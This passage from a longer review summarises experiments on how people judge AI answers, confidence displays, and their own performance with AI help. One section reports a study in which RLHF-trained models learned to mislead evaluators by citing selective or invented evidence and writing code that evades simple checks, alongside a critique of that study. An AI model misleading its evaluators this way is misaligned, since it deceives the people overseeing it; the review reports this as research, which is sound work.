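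The choice of questions probably made the overestimates larger. The researchers picked questions to cover the whole range of the models' confidence, including very low confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Someone who expected a chatbot to do as well as it usually does would have looked overconfident. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, though, because AUC doesn't depend on how high people's confidence is overall.

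Participants who thought they knew a subject were no better at judging the AI's answers about it. With GPT-3.5, those who expected to get more than half of a subject's questions right had an AUC of 0.60, compared with 0.58 for the rest, and the evidence didn't support a real difference. Their calibration errors were almost identical, and the results were the same for PaLM 2. But these are self-ratings, and few participants claimed to know much. The typical participant expected to score between 30% and 45% on four-option questions, depending on the subject. Steyvers and colleagues didn't test anyone without the AI's help, so we can't tell from their study whether skill at the task would have helped people judge the AI's answers.

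### Longer answers and surer wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to write nine versions of each answer. Each version combined one of three phrases, "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", with a long explanation, a short one or none. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. Another 179 people rated the answers, each seeing only one version of any answer.

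People were more confident in answers with surer wording and in answers with longer explanations. The longer explanations didn't help them find mistakes: their AUC, where 0.5 is chance, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model said only how sure it was. The researchers had spread the nine versions evenly across the questions, so neither length nor wording was related to whether an answer was right. It was still reasonable for people to rely on the wording, because they had no way of knowing that it was arbitrary. The experiment didn't vary fluency separately.

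The researchers then estimated the effect of matching the wording to the model's internal confidence. They kept only the ratings where the two matched, such as when someone had read "I am not sure" on an answer the model had given a low probability. Both gaps were clearly smaller in this subset than with the default explanations.

This simulation reused existing ratings, so nobody in the study used an AI whose wording was consistently honest. People who used one might learn to rely on its wording, which could shrink the gaps further. They might also stop noticing the wording after a few hundred answers.

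Length seems to impress people outside the laboratory too. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 48 students in 17 teams through weekly problem-solving sessions with an AI teammate. The sessions took place at some point after March 2025, and the AI ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In some teams the AI challenged ideas that the group had accepted too quickly. In others it encouraged quiet members to speak and was instructed not to propose solutions.

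Students rated the AI as more helpful in sessions where it said more and less helpful in sessions where it said less. Their trust in AI before the course made no difference. Nixon and colleagues conclude that students kept adjusting their opinion to the AI's behaviour and didn't just rely on their prejudices. That may be right, but the behaviour they responded to was the amount of text. The researchers didn't measure the quality of the AI's contributions, so students may have given higher ratings because the AI helped more or only because it wrote more. The researchers also didn't measure the students' skill at the task.

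Students rated the encouraging version of the AI less helpful in every session, and some called it a "yes-man" or an "annoying cheerleader". Yet the teams that worked with it, who at first had a lower opinion of their own collaboration than the other teams had of theirs, had a higher one by the end. Helpfulness ratings can therefore miss changes in how well a team thinks it is working together. The researchers can't say whether the AI caused the improvement or the teams bonded over putting up with it.

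### Confidence that tells people when to take over

An AI that makes more mistakes than another can be the better partner if its confidence shows which of its answers are wrong. Suppose an AI gets 55 questions in 100 right and is confident about exactly those 55. Someone who is also right 55% of the time can accept those answers and do the other 45 questions herself. If those 45 are no harder for her than the rest, she gets about 25 of them right, so together they get about 80 right.

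If her AI gets 66 right but is equally confident about every answer, she can't tell when to overrule it. If she also can't tell which of her own answers to trust, the best she can do is accept all of the AI's answers and score 66.

Li and Steyvers tested this with 110 people online. In each of 100 rounds, people watched coloured dots move across a screen for three seconds and chose the most common of four colours. They then saw an AI's answer and its confidence, could change their own answer, and found out whether they and the AI were right. The researchers set the AI's accuracy and the quality of its confidence, and gave each person one of five versions of the AI.

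| AI's accuracy | AUC of the AI's confidence | People's accuracy before advice | People's accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

People did significantly better with the 55% AI than with the first three, even though those three were right more often. They came close to the 80% in the example above, probably because the feedback taught them how much to trust the AI's confidence. But in an office, people often never find out which answers were wrong.

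Task skill matters here because a person who knows an answer is doubtful still has to find a better one. Someone who could only guess among the four colours would get about 11 of the 45 doubtful questions right, for a total of 66 correct answers, and would do just as well with the AI that is equally confident about everything. Li and Steyvers recorded how well people did alone, but didn't test whether more skilled people gained more from an AI whose confidence was informative.

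The earlier experiments showed the same limit. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better at recognising doubtful answers, but their final answers were no more accurate. Across the multiple-choice experiments, people agreed with the AI 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, and the AI would have been right on 39% of those questions. They would have needed to know the subject or look up the answer to use the warning.

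Real language models also fall well short of an AUC of 0.99. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collected published AUCs for factual questions and found that most lay between 0.70 and 0.85. These figures come from old models, such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may do better. In the dots experiment, an AI with an AUC of 0.76 raised people's final accuracy by only two percentage points compared with one whose confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

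Yona and colleagues also simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUC of 0.71. To cut the error rate to 5% by discarding low-confidence answers, its users would also have to discard 52% of the right answers. With an AUC of 0.85, they would still lose about 28% of them.

One proposal is that models should at least express their uncertainty honestly, with "I am confident" meaning that the model would probably give the same answer if asked again. Readers could then tell when the model's answers vary, but not when it is consistently wrong. To catch those mistakes, they would still need their own knowledge or another source.

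### When a badly calibrated AI teaches people better calibration

*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration*, a preprint dated November 2026, describes an experiment in which the only confidence display that helped was one that didn't match the AI's accuracy. This is surprising because it seems obvious that the two should match.

Three hundred novices looked at images of white blood cells and estimated the chance that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 images and learned the correct answer after each one. Then they judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged 180 images with no AI and no feedback.

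The AI was an image classifier that was right about 94% of the time. The researchers had trained it on people's probability estimates, so its probabilities were as cautious as theirs and much less certain than its accuracy justified. One group saw these probabilities, another saw them after the researchers had adjusted them to match the AI's accuracy, and a third saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

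All three groups started out too certain. They were right about 70% of the time, yet almost half of their estimates were 10% or lower, or 90% or higher. Miscalibration, measured by the squared term from the Brier score (where zero is perfect), fell from 0.063 to 0.041 in the group that saw the cautious probabilities and barely changed in the other two. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group.

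The result is understandable because the right level of confidence depends on how often a person is right. An AI that is right 94% of the time should be nearly certain about most images, but a novice who is right 70% of the time shouldn't be. Novices who copy a well-calibrated AI's certainty will be overconfident, while those who copy an overly cautious AI may end up with about the right level of confidence. People seem to have copied the AI's general level of certainty, but they didn't learn which cells to be less sure about, since their discrimination improved no more than that of the other groups.

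The study measured how well people judged cells once the AI was no longer available. It did not ask them to judge the AI, and the researchers had already told them how accurate it was. Someone deciding whether to accept the AI's prediction would be better off with the adjusted probabilities, because they may reject good advice if the display shows 70% when the AI is nearly always right. They could rank the predictions equally well from either display, because the adjustment changed the probabilities but not their order across images.

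No experts took part. The display helped the novices, but an expert who was as accurate as the AI would presumably become too cautious by copying it, so it might harm people who are skilled at the task.

### Did people reject confident accusations?

Confidence doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) asked 373 people to read ten personal stories each, about events such as car accidents, and decide whether the writers were lying. A fictitious AI gave its opinion on a scale from −50 (certainly a lie) to +50 (certainly true), and people answered on the same scale. Half the participants learned that the AI was 54% accurate and half that it was 89% accurate, and its answers matched those figures.

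People's answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's when the AI called a story a lie, but only 5 points closer to "lie" when it called a story true. The more confident the AI was that a story was a lie, the further people's answers were from the AI's. The researchers suggest that people tend to assume others are honest, and that accusing someone of lying has negative social consequences.

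The link with confidence may come largely from how the researchers measured rejection. Suppose someone ignores the AI and always answers +20 because she thinks most people are fairly honest. When the AI rates a story as a lie, she is 65 points away from a confident rating of −45 but only 25 away from a hesitant −5. When it rates a story as true, at +5 or +45, she is 15 or 25 points away. Her distance from the AI therefore grows much more with its confidence when it rates a story as a lie than when it rates one as true. The researchers found a similar pattern when they looked at the size of the differences. People may have produced this pattern without distrusting confidence, simply because they were reluctant to call a story a lie and gave the AI only partial attention.

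It also wasn't a mistake to disregard the AI's confidence, because the researchers had assigned it at random, so a very confident verdict was no more likely to be right than a hesitant one. The AI's overall accuracy was the useful sign, but people gave it too little weight. With the AI that was 89% accurate, they ranked a true story above a false one 76% of the time, while the AI's scores did so 90% of the time. With the AI that was 54% accurate, people did about as badly as the AI.

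Loconte and colleagues found that people who thought they were better than the AI at spotting lies departed further from its answers. The study didn't test how well people could spot lies without the AI, so we don't know whether the more skilled participants were right to depart from it. Participants may not have had much skill, since in the earlier research the paper reviews, ordinary people performed at about chance and police officers did little better.

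### Training an AI to sound right

Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons, neither of which they tested, why a model's explanations sound surer than its internal confidence warrants. Once a model has written an answer, the text most likely to follow may be text that supports it. People may also like long, detailed explanations, in which case training on their preferences would make models produce more of them.

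Developers commonly train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and further training makes highly rated kinds of output more common. If raters sometimes mistake a wrong answer for a right one, this training could reward whatever made the wrong answer convincing.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* with two small models, LLaMA-2-7B and Deepseek-Coder-7B. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage, and 35 freelancers had three minutes to decide whether it had chosen correctly. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests.

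During training, the researchers used automated substitutes for human approval. On the reading task, they tried one that imitated people's judgements of similar answers and another that imitated chatbot users' general preferences. On the programming task, a program earned approval by passing the two simplest available tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

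| Task and source of approval | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar answers | 42.9% | 58.5% | up from 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 40.8% | 48.2% | up from 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | up by 18.3 points |

The models hardly improved at the tasks, but evaluators approved their work 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators were wrong more than half the time. On the reading task, the trained model supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. On the programming task, it wrote programs that were harder to read and contained fewer of the errors people usually look for.

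Later work casts serious doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that they think made the training unrealistic and especially likely to produce this kind of cheating. When they corrected the problems in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They accept that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. But the size of the effect in the original experiments is probably not a good guide to what ordinary training does.

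The main results also combine all the evaluators on each task, so they don't show whether better readers or programmers accepted fewer wrong answers. The evaluators could have checked the work, since they had the passage or program in front of them, but with limited time even capable people may have relied on signs such as confidence and fluency.

Both models were tiny by current standards, so their error rates can't be applied to the systems people use now. The experts in *EduPanel* missed many errors in a newer model's ratings, but the researchers had planted those errors, so the result is weak evidence on whether training on human approval makes a model's own mistakes more convincing. A direct test would measure people's skill, show them wrong answers that a current model gave before and after this training, and count how many each person accepted.

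## Estimating an AI's overall ability from oneself and from its record

A clerk who starts work with a new AI has to guess how good it is before she has seen any of its answers. She revises the guess as she finds out which answers were right, and uses it to decide what else to give the AI. One simple way to combine a guess with a record is

estimate = (w × starting guess + right answers) / (w + all answers seen)

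where w is the number of observed answers that her starting guess is worth to her. Suppose w is 20 and the AI is right 90% of the time. After 30 answers, 27 of them right, a clerk who started at 70% has an estimate of 82%, and one who started at 50% has an estimate of 74%. After 300 answers they are at 89% and 88%. The starting guess therefore matters most to people who have seen little of an AI, or who never find out which of its answers were right.

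### Guessing from oneself

Many people seem to base their first estimate of an AI's ability on their own. Someone who assumes an AI does about as well as she does will look like a good judge of any AI that happens to match her, as explained in the section on measurement.

People project onto each other. *Students' Perception Accuracy of Partners' AI Use* (Graf, Beinstingel et al., 2026) followed 103 pairs of students who spent a month programming a computer game together. Students reported how often they used AI for different kinds of work, such as debugging and writing tests, and guessed how often their partner did. Their guesses closely matched their own habits, with a median correlation of 0.73. After the researchers statistically removed this projection, the guesses correlated with the partners' own reports at only 0.16 in the middle of the project and 0.23 near the end. Projection was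 also a poor guide, because the partners' habits weren't very similar at first (a median correlation of 0.30) and became less so (0.20).

The figure of 0.73 probably overstates projection a little. If nearly everyone uses AI for debugging, a student who guesses that her partner does too may be thinking of students in general. The study was also about a human partner's habits, so it doesn't show that people project onto an AI.

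Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, gave 414 school maths questions to ChatGPT 3.5 in August 2023 and to adults recruited online. ChatGPT got 82% right and the adults 67%. ChatGPT missed roughly one question in five whether people found the questions easy or hard, so a question's difficulty for people barely helped predict whether ChatGPT would get it wrong.

The researchers then asked 911 people to predict how ChatGPT would do on particular questions, and 222 people to predict how a randomly chosen person would do, with a reward for accuracy. On average, participants thought a person's chance of success was about 33 percentage points lower on a question that 70% of people get wrong than on one that 20% get wrong, and ChatGPT's about 16 points lower. The true difference was 50 points for people and close to zero for ChatGPT. Participants thus expected questions that are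 harder for people to be harder for ChatGPT too, though the drop they expected was about half as large.

Their model of this has a number for the strength of projection, λ:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the AI

At λ = 1 people judge the AI entirely by human difficulty, and at λ = 0 they know which tasks are hard for the AI. Projection may be a reasonable fallback for people who know little about how AI works, so Dreyfuss and Raux don't regard it as a simple bias. Maths questions that are harder for people weren't harder for ChatGPT, but most people would have had no reason to expect this before seeing any results.

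Projection isn't limited to difficulty. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) asked people to predict the choices GPT-4o made when acting on behalf of a human user. On average, the predictions were much closer to what people chose themselves than to what GPT-4o chose.

A judge's own sense of difficulty may not even match other people's. *On the Perception of Difficulty* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2023) reports on ten photographs from a public dataset. An image classifier had low confidence on two of them, while people's confidence was medium to high. People's confidence also varied widely on almost every photograph. Ten photographs are far too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate the problem with asking "would I find this hard?"

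### What one mistake suggests

Projection also affects what people learn from an AI's answers. Suppose a partner is either strong or weak, with equal chances. A strong partner gets 99% of easy questions and 70% of hard ones right, and a weak one gets 80% and 20%. After a single answer, Bayes' rule gives these chances:

| What the judge sees | Chance that the partner is strong |
|---|---|
| Right answer to a hard question | 78% |
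| Right answer to an easy question | 55% |
| Wrong answer to a hard question | 27% |
| Wrong answer to an easy question | 5% |

It is sensible to judge a person's overall ability by the difficulty of the questions they fail, since someone who can't add fractions probably can't do calculus either. But ChatGPT 3.5 failed easy and hard questions about equally often, so a mistake on an easy question was no worse a sign than a mistake on a hard one. Participants in Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment still lowered their estimates more after ChatGPT failed an easy question, and raised them more after it solved a hard one.

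The same thing happened with a real product, Dewey, a chatbot on the website ParentData that answers questions about pregnancy and raising children. Dewey sometimes misunderstands a question and answers a different one. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expecting parents some of these failures from real users' conversations. All the answers were equally useless, but half the participants saw mistakes that a person might plausibly have made. For example, when someone asks which car seat to buy, advice about where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice about baby food.

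| | Saw understandable mistakes | Saw strange mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles | 49% | 39% |
| Used the chatbot afterwards | 3.3% | 1.3% |

The drop in people's estimates of Dewey's performance was 80% larger after the strange mistakes. Most of Dewey's answers are good, so the researchers conclude that people rejected a useful tool because its mistakes didn't look human. The effect on later use only just reached statistical significance and is based on only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other. Strange mistakes may also indicate worse overall performance in other systems, even if they didn't in this one.

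A more recent experiment found less of an effect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) predicted that people would offer less money to use a tool that failed on easy tasks than one that failed on hard tasks. The difficulty of the failed tasks had no significant effect on bids, though the paper notes that bidding may have been a poor way to measure the effect. Difficulty did affect how well people expected the tool to perform, mainly among those who rarely read or watch anything about AI. People who follow AI may have learned that it can fail at simple things, but the comparison between these groups was exploratory.

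### When people stop after a bad start

A mistake usually moves an estimate further than a success does, and it should. If someone starts with an estimate of 80% and gives it as much weight as ten observed answers, one right answer raises the estimate to 82% and one wrong answer lowers it to 73%. So a strong reaction to a single error isn't necessarily irrational, especially in someone who expected few errors.

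The formula gives the same estimate whether an AI makes its three mistakes at the beginning or at the end, but people seem to care about the order. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which the sequence of an AI's errors affected how much people over-relied on it. It also cites the well-known finding that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

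A bad first impression can last because it stops people from collecting more evidence. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, and people give up on it if they see any mistake in its first three answers. About half (49%) will give up and never see the later good answers that would have changed their minds. People who start out too optimistic keep using the AI, so they have a chance to find out they were wrong. Underestimates may therefore last longer than overestimates, even among people who draw sensible conclusions from what they see.

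### From one question to the next

People can't test an AI on every question they might ask it, so they see it answer a few and guess how it would do on others. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the way people do this the human generalisation function. It is the probability people assign to an AI answering question x correctly after seeing its answer to another question, x′.

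The researchers asked people online how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then showed them how a model had responded to a different question and asked for a new estimate. They never named the models, so nobody could rely on a model's reputation. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard collections of AI tests, covering subjects such as law, mathematics, literature and logical puzzles.

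In a pilot, most pairs of questions didn't change anyone's estimates. For example, knowing that an AI got a question about a sitcom right has little bearing on whether it can do arithmetic. Choosing pairs at random would have wasted most of the survey, so the researchers ran it in seven stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, and used more of those pairs in the next stage. They collected 18,972 examples in total.

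BERT could also predict people's reactions to new pairs. The test used 492 pairs, each judged by at least eight people. Given one pair that changed most people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT picked the right one 81% of the time (an AUC of 0.81). A simple rule based only on whether the first answer was right scored 60%, rising to 69% when it also used whether both questions came from the same task. GPT-4, given ten examples, scored 64%. So people generalise in fairly consistent ways, which depend on the specific content of the questions as well as their broad subject.

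People were more likely to revise their estimate after a wrong answer than after a right one, with BERT's average predicted chance of a revision at 46% and 32% respectively. Difficulty also seemed to matter. In one example, people were unlikely to revise their view of whether an AI could answer a complex chemistry question after it got a basic question about colour right, but more likely to after it got the basic question wrong. Dreyfuss and Raux's model would predict this.

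### How a better model can do worse

Vafa and colleagues use this to argue that a more capable AI can be worse in practice. In a hypothetical example, one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each of the three kinds. She works out that the first model can do only arithmetic, so she gives it just the arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The second model's success with some calculus convinces her that it can do all calculus, so she gives it all 300 questions and gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

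The second model can correctly answer every question the first one can and more, but it's right on only 67% of the questions she gives it. She still gains from using it if a wrong answer does less harm than a right one does good, but if a wrong answer does more harm, she would have been better off with the first model.

To see whether real models have this problem, the researchers scored people's expectations against eight models' actual answers. If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and b is the chance people give the answer of being right, then

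score = yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

The first part rewards people for expecting right answers and the second for doubting wrong ones. The number α is how much worse a wrong answer is than a missed right one. A person with a given α should use the AI only when she thinks its chance of being right is at least α/(1 + α), which is 50% when α is 1 and 99% when α is 99. The researchers divided each score by the highest one possible. Here are four of the eight models:

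| Model | Use it if at least 50% sure | At least 90% sure | At least 99% sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 was the best of the eight models when mistakes had minor consequences and the worst when they had very serious ones. Alpaca, a tiny model, went from worst to best as the consequences grew more serious. The researchers' explanation is that people who see a larger model give an impressive answer become too confident in its other answers.

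The reversal is small, with GPT-4 and Alpaca differing by only 0.013 at the 99% threshold. The researchers calculated the scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions, using BERT's predictions in place of real people's beliefs. With α at 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the wrong answers, and dividing by the highest possible score removes the effect of how many wrong answers there are. Suppose people doubt two models' mistakes equally, but one model makes 10 mistakes in 100 questions and the other makes 40. Their scores will be about the same, although someone who trusts both models will accept four times as many wrong answers from the second. The experiment is good evidence that people are no better at spotting where GPT-4 fails than where much weaker models fail, but it doesn't show that a hospital would have been safer with Alpaca.

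All eight models are now obsolete, and apparently nobody has repeated the survey with current ones. Vafa and colleagues expected people's generalisations to change as they learned more about AI, and recommended collecting new data over time. They showed people only one answer at a time. They also looked at people as a group, so the study can't show whether those who know a subject generalise better than those who don't.

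### All or nothing

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people may also expect an AI's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. Someone who thinks of ability as a single quantity would expect an AI that beats people on hard questions to beat them on easy ones too.

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects this. They divided their maths questions into an easy set, on which people were right 78% of the time and the AI 66%, and a hard set, on which people were right 23% of the time and the AI 66%. Participants decided 60 times whether to give a question to a person or to the AI, and learned after each decision whether their pick had answered correctly. They then chose who should answer ten more questions from each set.

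| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| People do everything | 10.1 |
| The AI does everything | 13.2 |
| People do the easy questions, the AI the hard ones | 14.4 |

For half the participants, the AI had a name and typed out its answers like a chatbot. In this group, 55% made the best choice and 34% gave the AI everything. For the others, the researchers described the AI as a neutral "black box", and 73% made the best choice while 15% gave the AI everything. A human-like appearance seems to encourage people to expect the AI to have human-like strengths and weaknesses.

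Participants lost only about one right answer in 20 by giving the AI everything, so some may not have thought very hard about whether to do so. The study also had only 117 participants. Still, after 60 rounds with better feedback than most people get at work, many of them had not noticed a 12-point difference on the easy questions.

### Learning from a record with feedback

People learn from feedback, but they tend to underestimate how much partners differ. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026), 46 people judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. After each judgement, they saw a simulated adviser's answer and confidence rating, gave a final answer, and learned the correct one. They did 54 rounds with each of seven advisers. The advisers were computer programs built from each participant's own results, so the study involved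 no real AI system.

One adviser was about 20 percentage points more accurate than the participant, and another was about 20 points less accurate. Participants thought the first was 10 points better than themselves and the second 6 points worse. They recognized which adviser was more accurate, but they estimated the gap between the two at 16 points when it was about 40.

Participants also overestimated nearly everyone. On average, they thought the advisers were right 56% of the time, when the actual figure was 45%, and that they themselves were right 55% of the time, when the actual figure was 46%. They could have been projecting their inflated view of their own accuracy onto the advisers. They could also have judged the advisers independently and made the same kind of mistake, which would have produced the same numbers because the researchers had made the advisers about as accurate as the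 participants on average.

Participants failed to learn whose confidence to trust. One adviser was much more confident when it was right than when it was wrong, and another's confidence had nothing to do with whether it was right. In their estimates, participants didn't reliably distinguish the two. They did rate the adviser with informative confidence as 7 points more accurate than themselves, although it was no more accurate. This failure matters because in Li and Steyvers' experiment, an AI with informative confidence helped people more than one that was right more often.

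Participants also gave the advisers too little influence. On average, they moved 36% of the way from their own answer to the adviser's, when they should have moved about 50% for an adviser as good as themselves.

### Learning without feedback

The psychologists Niccolò Pescetelli and Nick Yeung found that people who get no feedback use their own confidence instead. These people think more highly of a partner for agreeing with answers they feel sure of.

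A judge can estimate an AI's ability from how often it agrees with her own answers, but the estimate's reliability depends on her skill. As shown in the section on checking, a judge who is right a share p of the time and an AI that is right a share q of the time agree on pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) of yes/no questions if their mistakes are independent. Each extra percentage point of accuracy in the AI therefore raises agreement by 2p − 1 points. That is 0.8 points for a judge who is right 90% of the time, but only 0.2 points for one who is right 60% of the time. For a judge who is guessing, it is zero, because she agrees with the AI half the time however accurate it is.

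Suppose the judge knows her own accuracy and wants to find out whether an AI is right 80% of the time or only 60%, with no more than a 5% chance of being wrong either way. She needs to see roughly this many answers:

| How she learns about the AI | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Feedback on every answer | 50 |
| Comparison with her own answers, right 90% of the time | 90 |
| Comparison with her own answers, right 70% of the time | 400 |
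| Comparison with her own answers, right 60% of the time | 1,700 |

A skilled judge can do almost without feedback, while a weak one would need years of work to learn the same thing.

Confidence helps a weak judge if she is right more often when she feels sure. Suppose the 60% judge feels sure of one answer in five and is right on 95% of those. If she looks only at these answers, she needs about 70 of them, which takes 350 questions instead of 1,700. This assumes that the AI is as accurate on those questions as on the rest. If her confident answers are often wrong, she'll mark the AI down for correct answers that differ from hers, as the dual-burden account would predict.

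A judge may also skip the arithmetic and count every disagreement as a mistake by the AI, like the graders in the earlier example. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, the 90% judge would then estimate 88% and the 60% judge 59%, so both would think the AI is about as good as they are. People could therefore seem to be projecting even if they had no starting guess and only counted how often the AI agreed with them.

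Skilled judges should therefore learn an AI's accuracy faster when nobody tells them the answers, and the difference should shrink when somebody does. No study seems to have tested this directly. Zonca and colleagues gave feedback in every round, so their experiment can't show whether the prediction is right. They found that people whose confidence better separated their right answers from their wrong ones made better use of advice, even after controlling for accuracy at the task. But that finding is about how people used the advisers' answers, not how fast they learned how accurate the advisers were.

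### When the AI changes

A colleague's ability usually changes slowly, but an AI's can change overnight when its developer updates it. Suppose a clerk has seen an AI get 160 of 200 answers right, and an update then raises its accuracy from 80% to 95%. After 50 more answers, her overall count would give an accuracy of about 83%. Counting only the last 50 answers would give her a figure close to 95%, but if the update had changed nothing, she would be discarding most of her useful evidence. An update that fixes old weaknesses and creates new ones is even worse, because her overall estimate can stay correct while she keeps checking the wrong topics.

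Dreyfuss and Raux also used a mathematical model to study the effects of projection as an AI steadily improves. The model predicts that people adopt the AI too late, because its failures on easy tasks make it look worse than it is. Once they adopt it, they use it for everything, including tasks that people still do better. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test these predictions experimentally. The learning experiments above can't show how quickly people notice an update, because the partners in them all had fixed abilities.

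### Telling people what an AI is good at

If people are slow to learn an AI's strengths and weaknesses, telling them seems natural. Behzad and colleagues tried this with 272 people, who looked at facts such as someone's age, job and education and guessed whether the person earned more than $80,000. The AI was a random forest, an older kind of classifier, trained on American census data from 2018, and it got 80% of the questions right. After each guess, everyone found out whether they had been right.

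| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer, after learning that it is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence | 82.5% |
| Its answer and its accuracy for similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without an AI. This makes sense because people and the AI were about equally accurate, so knowing the AI's overall accuracy couldn't help people decide whether to trust it or themselves when they disagreed. They needed to know which cases the AI was more likely to get wrong. The gains were small, though, and the researchers recruited the people without an AI separately, so that group may have differed in other ways.

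The information also did harm when it was misleading. The researchers chose the cases so that, for half of the AI's mistakes, its confidence and its accuracy for similar people were above average. People who saw these figures were more likely to accept those mistakes than people who saw only the AI's answer. They were less likely to accept the other mistakes, where the figures gave good reason for doubt. To find the AI's weak spots, the researchers trained a second program to predict its mistakes, but it was right only 66% of the time.

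In a second experiment with 43 new participants, Zonca and colleagues told people exactly how accurate each adviser was, how confident it was on average and how well its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. They also gave participants the same facts about their own performance. Participants could now tell the advisers apart on all three measures, including the one that people had missed in the first experiment. Yet they used the advice hardly any better. Their accuracy rose by 10 points after advice, compared with 9 points in the first experiment, and they still moved only about 35% of the way towards the adviser's answer. Even with an adviser described as 20 points more accurate than they were, they ended up less accurate than if they had copied it every time.

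## Judging one's own work when an AI helped

A clerk who answers every letter herself can judge her skill by how many of her replies are right, say 70 in 100. Once an AI drafts the replies, that number no longer measures her own skill. A colleague who would get only 50 right alone can get 80 right by sending out the AI's drafts unread, and so look better than she did working alone.

In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, a review with no new data, Koch (2026) argues that AI improves people's output much faster than their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the output. Fluent explanations add to the problem, because someone who has just read one may feel that she could have written it.

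A school experiment that Koch summarises shows that students can do better work with AI while learning less. Some of the 994 students practised maths with one of two tutors based on GPT-4. Those with the plain version did 48% better in practice sessions, but on a later test without AI they did 17% worse than students who had practised without it. A version designed to protect learning raised practice results by 127% and avoided much of the later loss. A student who used the plain version and judged her maths by her practice marks would have thought the tutor had improved it, when the test results suggest the opposite.

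### Estimating a score on a law-school test

Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of self-assessment with AI, in *Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction*. In their first study, 246 people in the United States solved 20 logic problems from the law-school admission test. They had a May 2024 version of GPT-4o on the same screen and had to send it at least one prompt per problem. They rated their confidence in each answer, and at the end they estimated how many they had got right.

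The second study had 452 people, of whom 245 used the AI and 207 didn't. The researchers promised everyone a 50 pence bonus for an accurate estimate, in case people in the first study hadn't tried to be accurate.

| Group | Actual score out of 20 | Estimated score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| First study, with AI | 13.0 | 16.5 | +3.5 |
| Second study, with AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
| Second study, without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |

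In the second study, people who used AI clearly overestimated their scores, but people who worked without it did so by about the same amount. Scores were 3.6 points higher with AI, and estimates were 3.5 points higher. The first study had no comparison group, so the researchers compared its participants with the 3,543 people who had taken the same test without AI in a study by Jansen and colleagues. That comparison suggested that AI roughly doubled the overestimation, but the second study didn't confirm this.

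AI didn't change discrimination either. The AUC of people's confidence in their own answers was 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, where 0.5 is chance. People judged themselves about as badly without AI as with it, so the study Koch relies on most gives little support to his claim that AI makes self-assessment less accurate.

Much of the overestimate with AI may come from overestimating the AI itself. After the first study, participants guessed on average that GPT-4o would have got 17.7 right on its own, though a few impossible answers above 20 may have inflated this figure. It actually averaged 13.65 over 100 runs. About 59% of participants described an approach that the researchers classed as high trust, which mostly meant pasting in the question and taking the answer. Someone who does this gets roughly the AI's score, so her estimate of her own score is in effect an estimate of the AI's.

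This also means the direction of the error depends on how good the AI is. GPT-4o got about two-thirds of these problems right, while Ku reported a perfect score on the full test by a newer model in April 2026. Someone who copied every answer from a perfect AI and still expected to get 17 out of 20 would underestimate her score by three points.

### Did the Dunning–Kruger pattern disappear?

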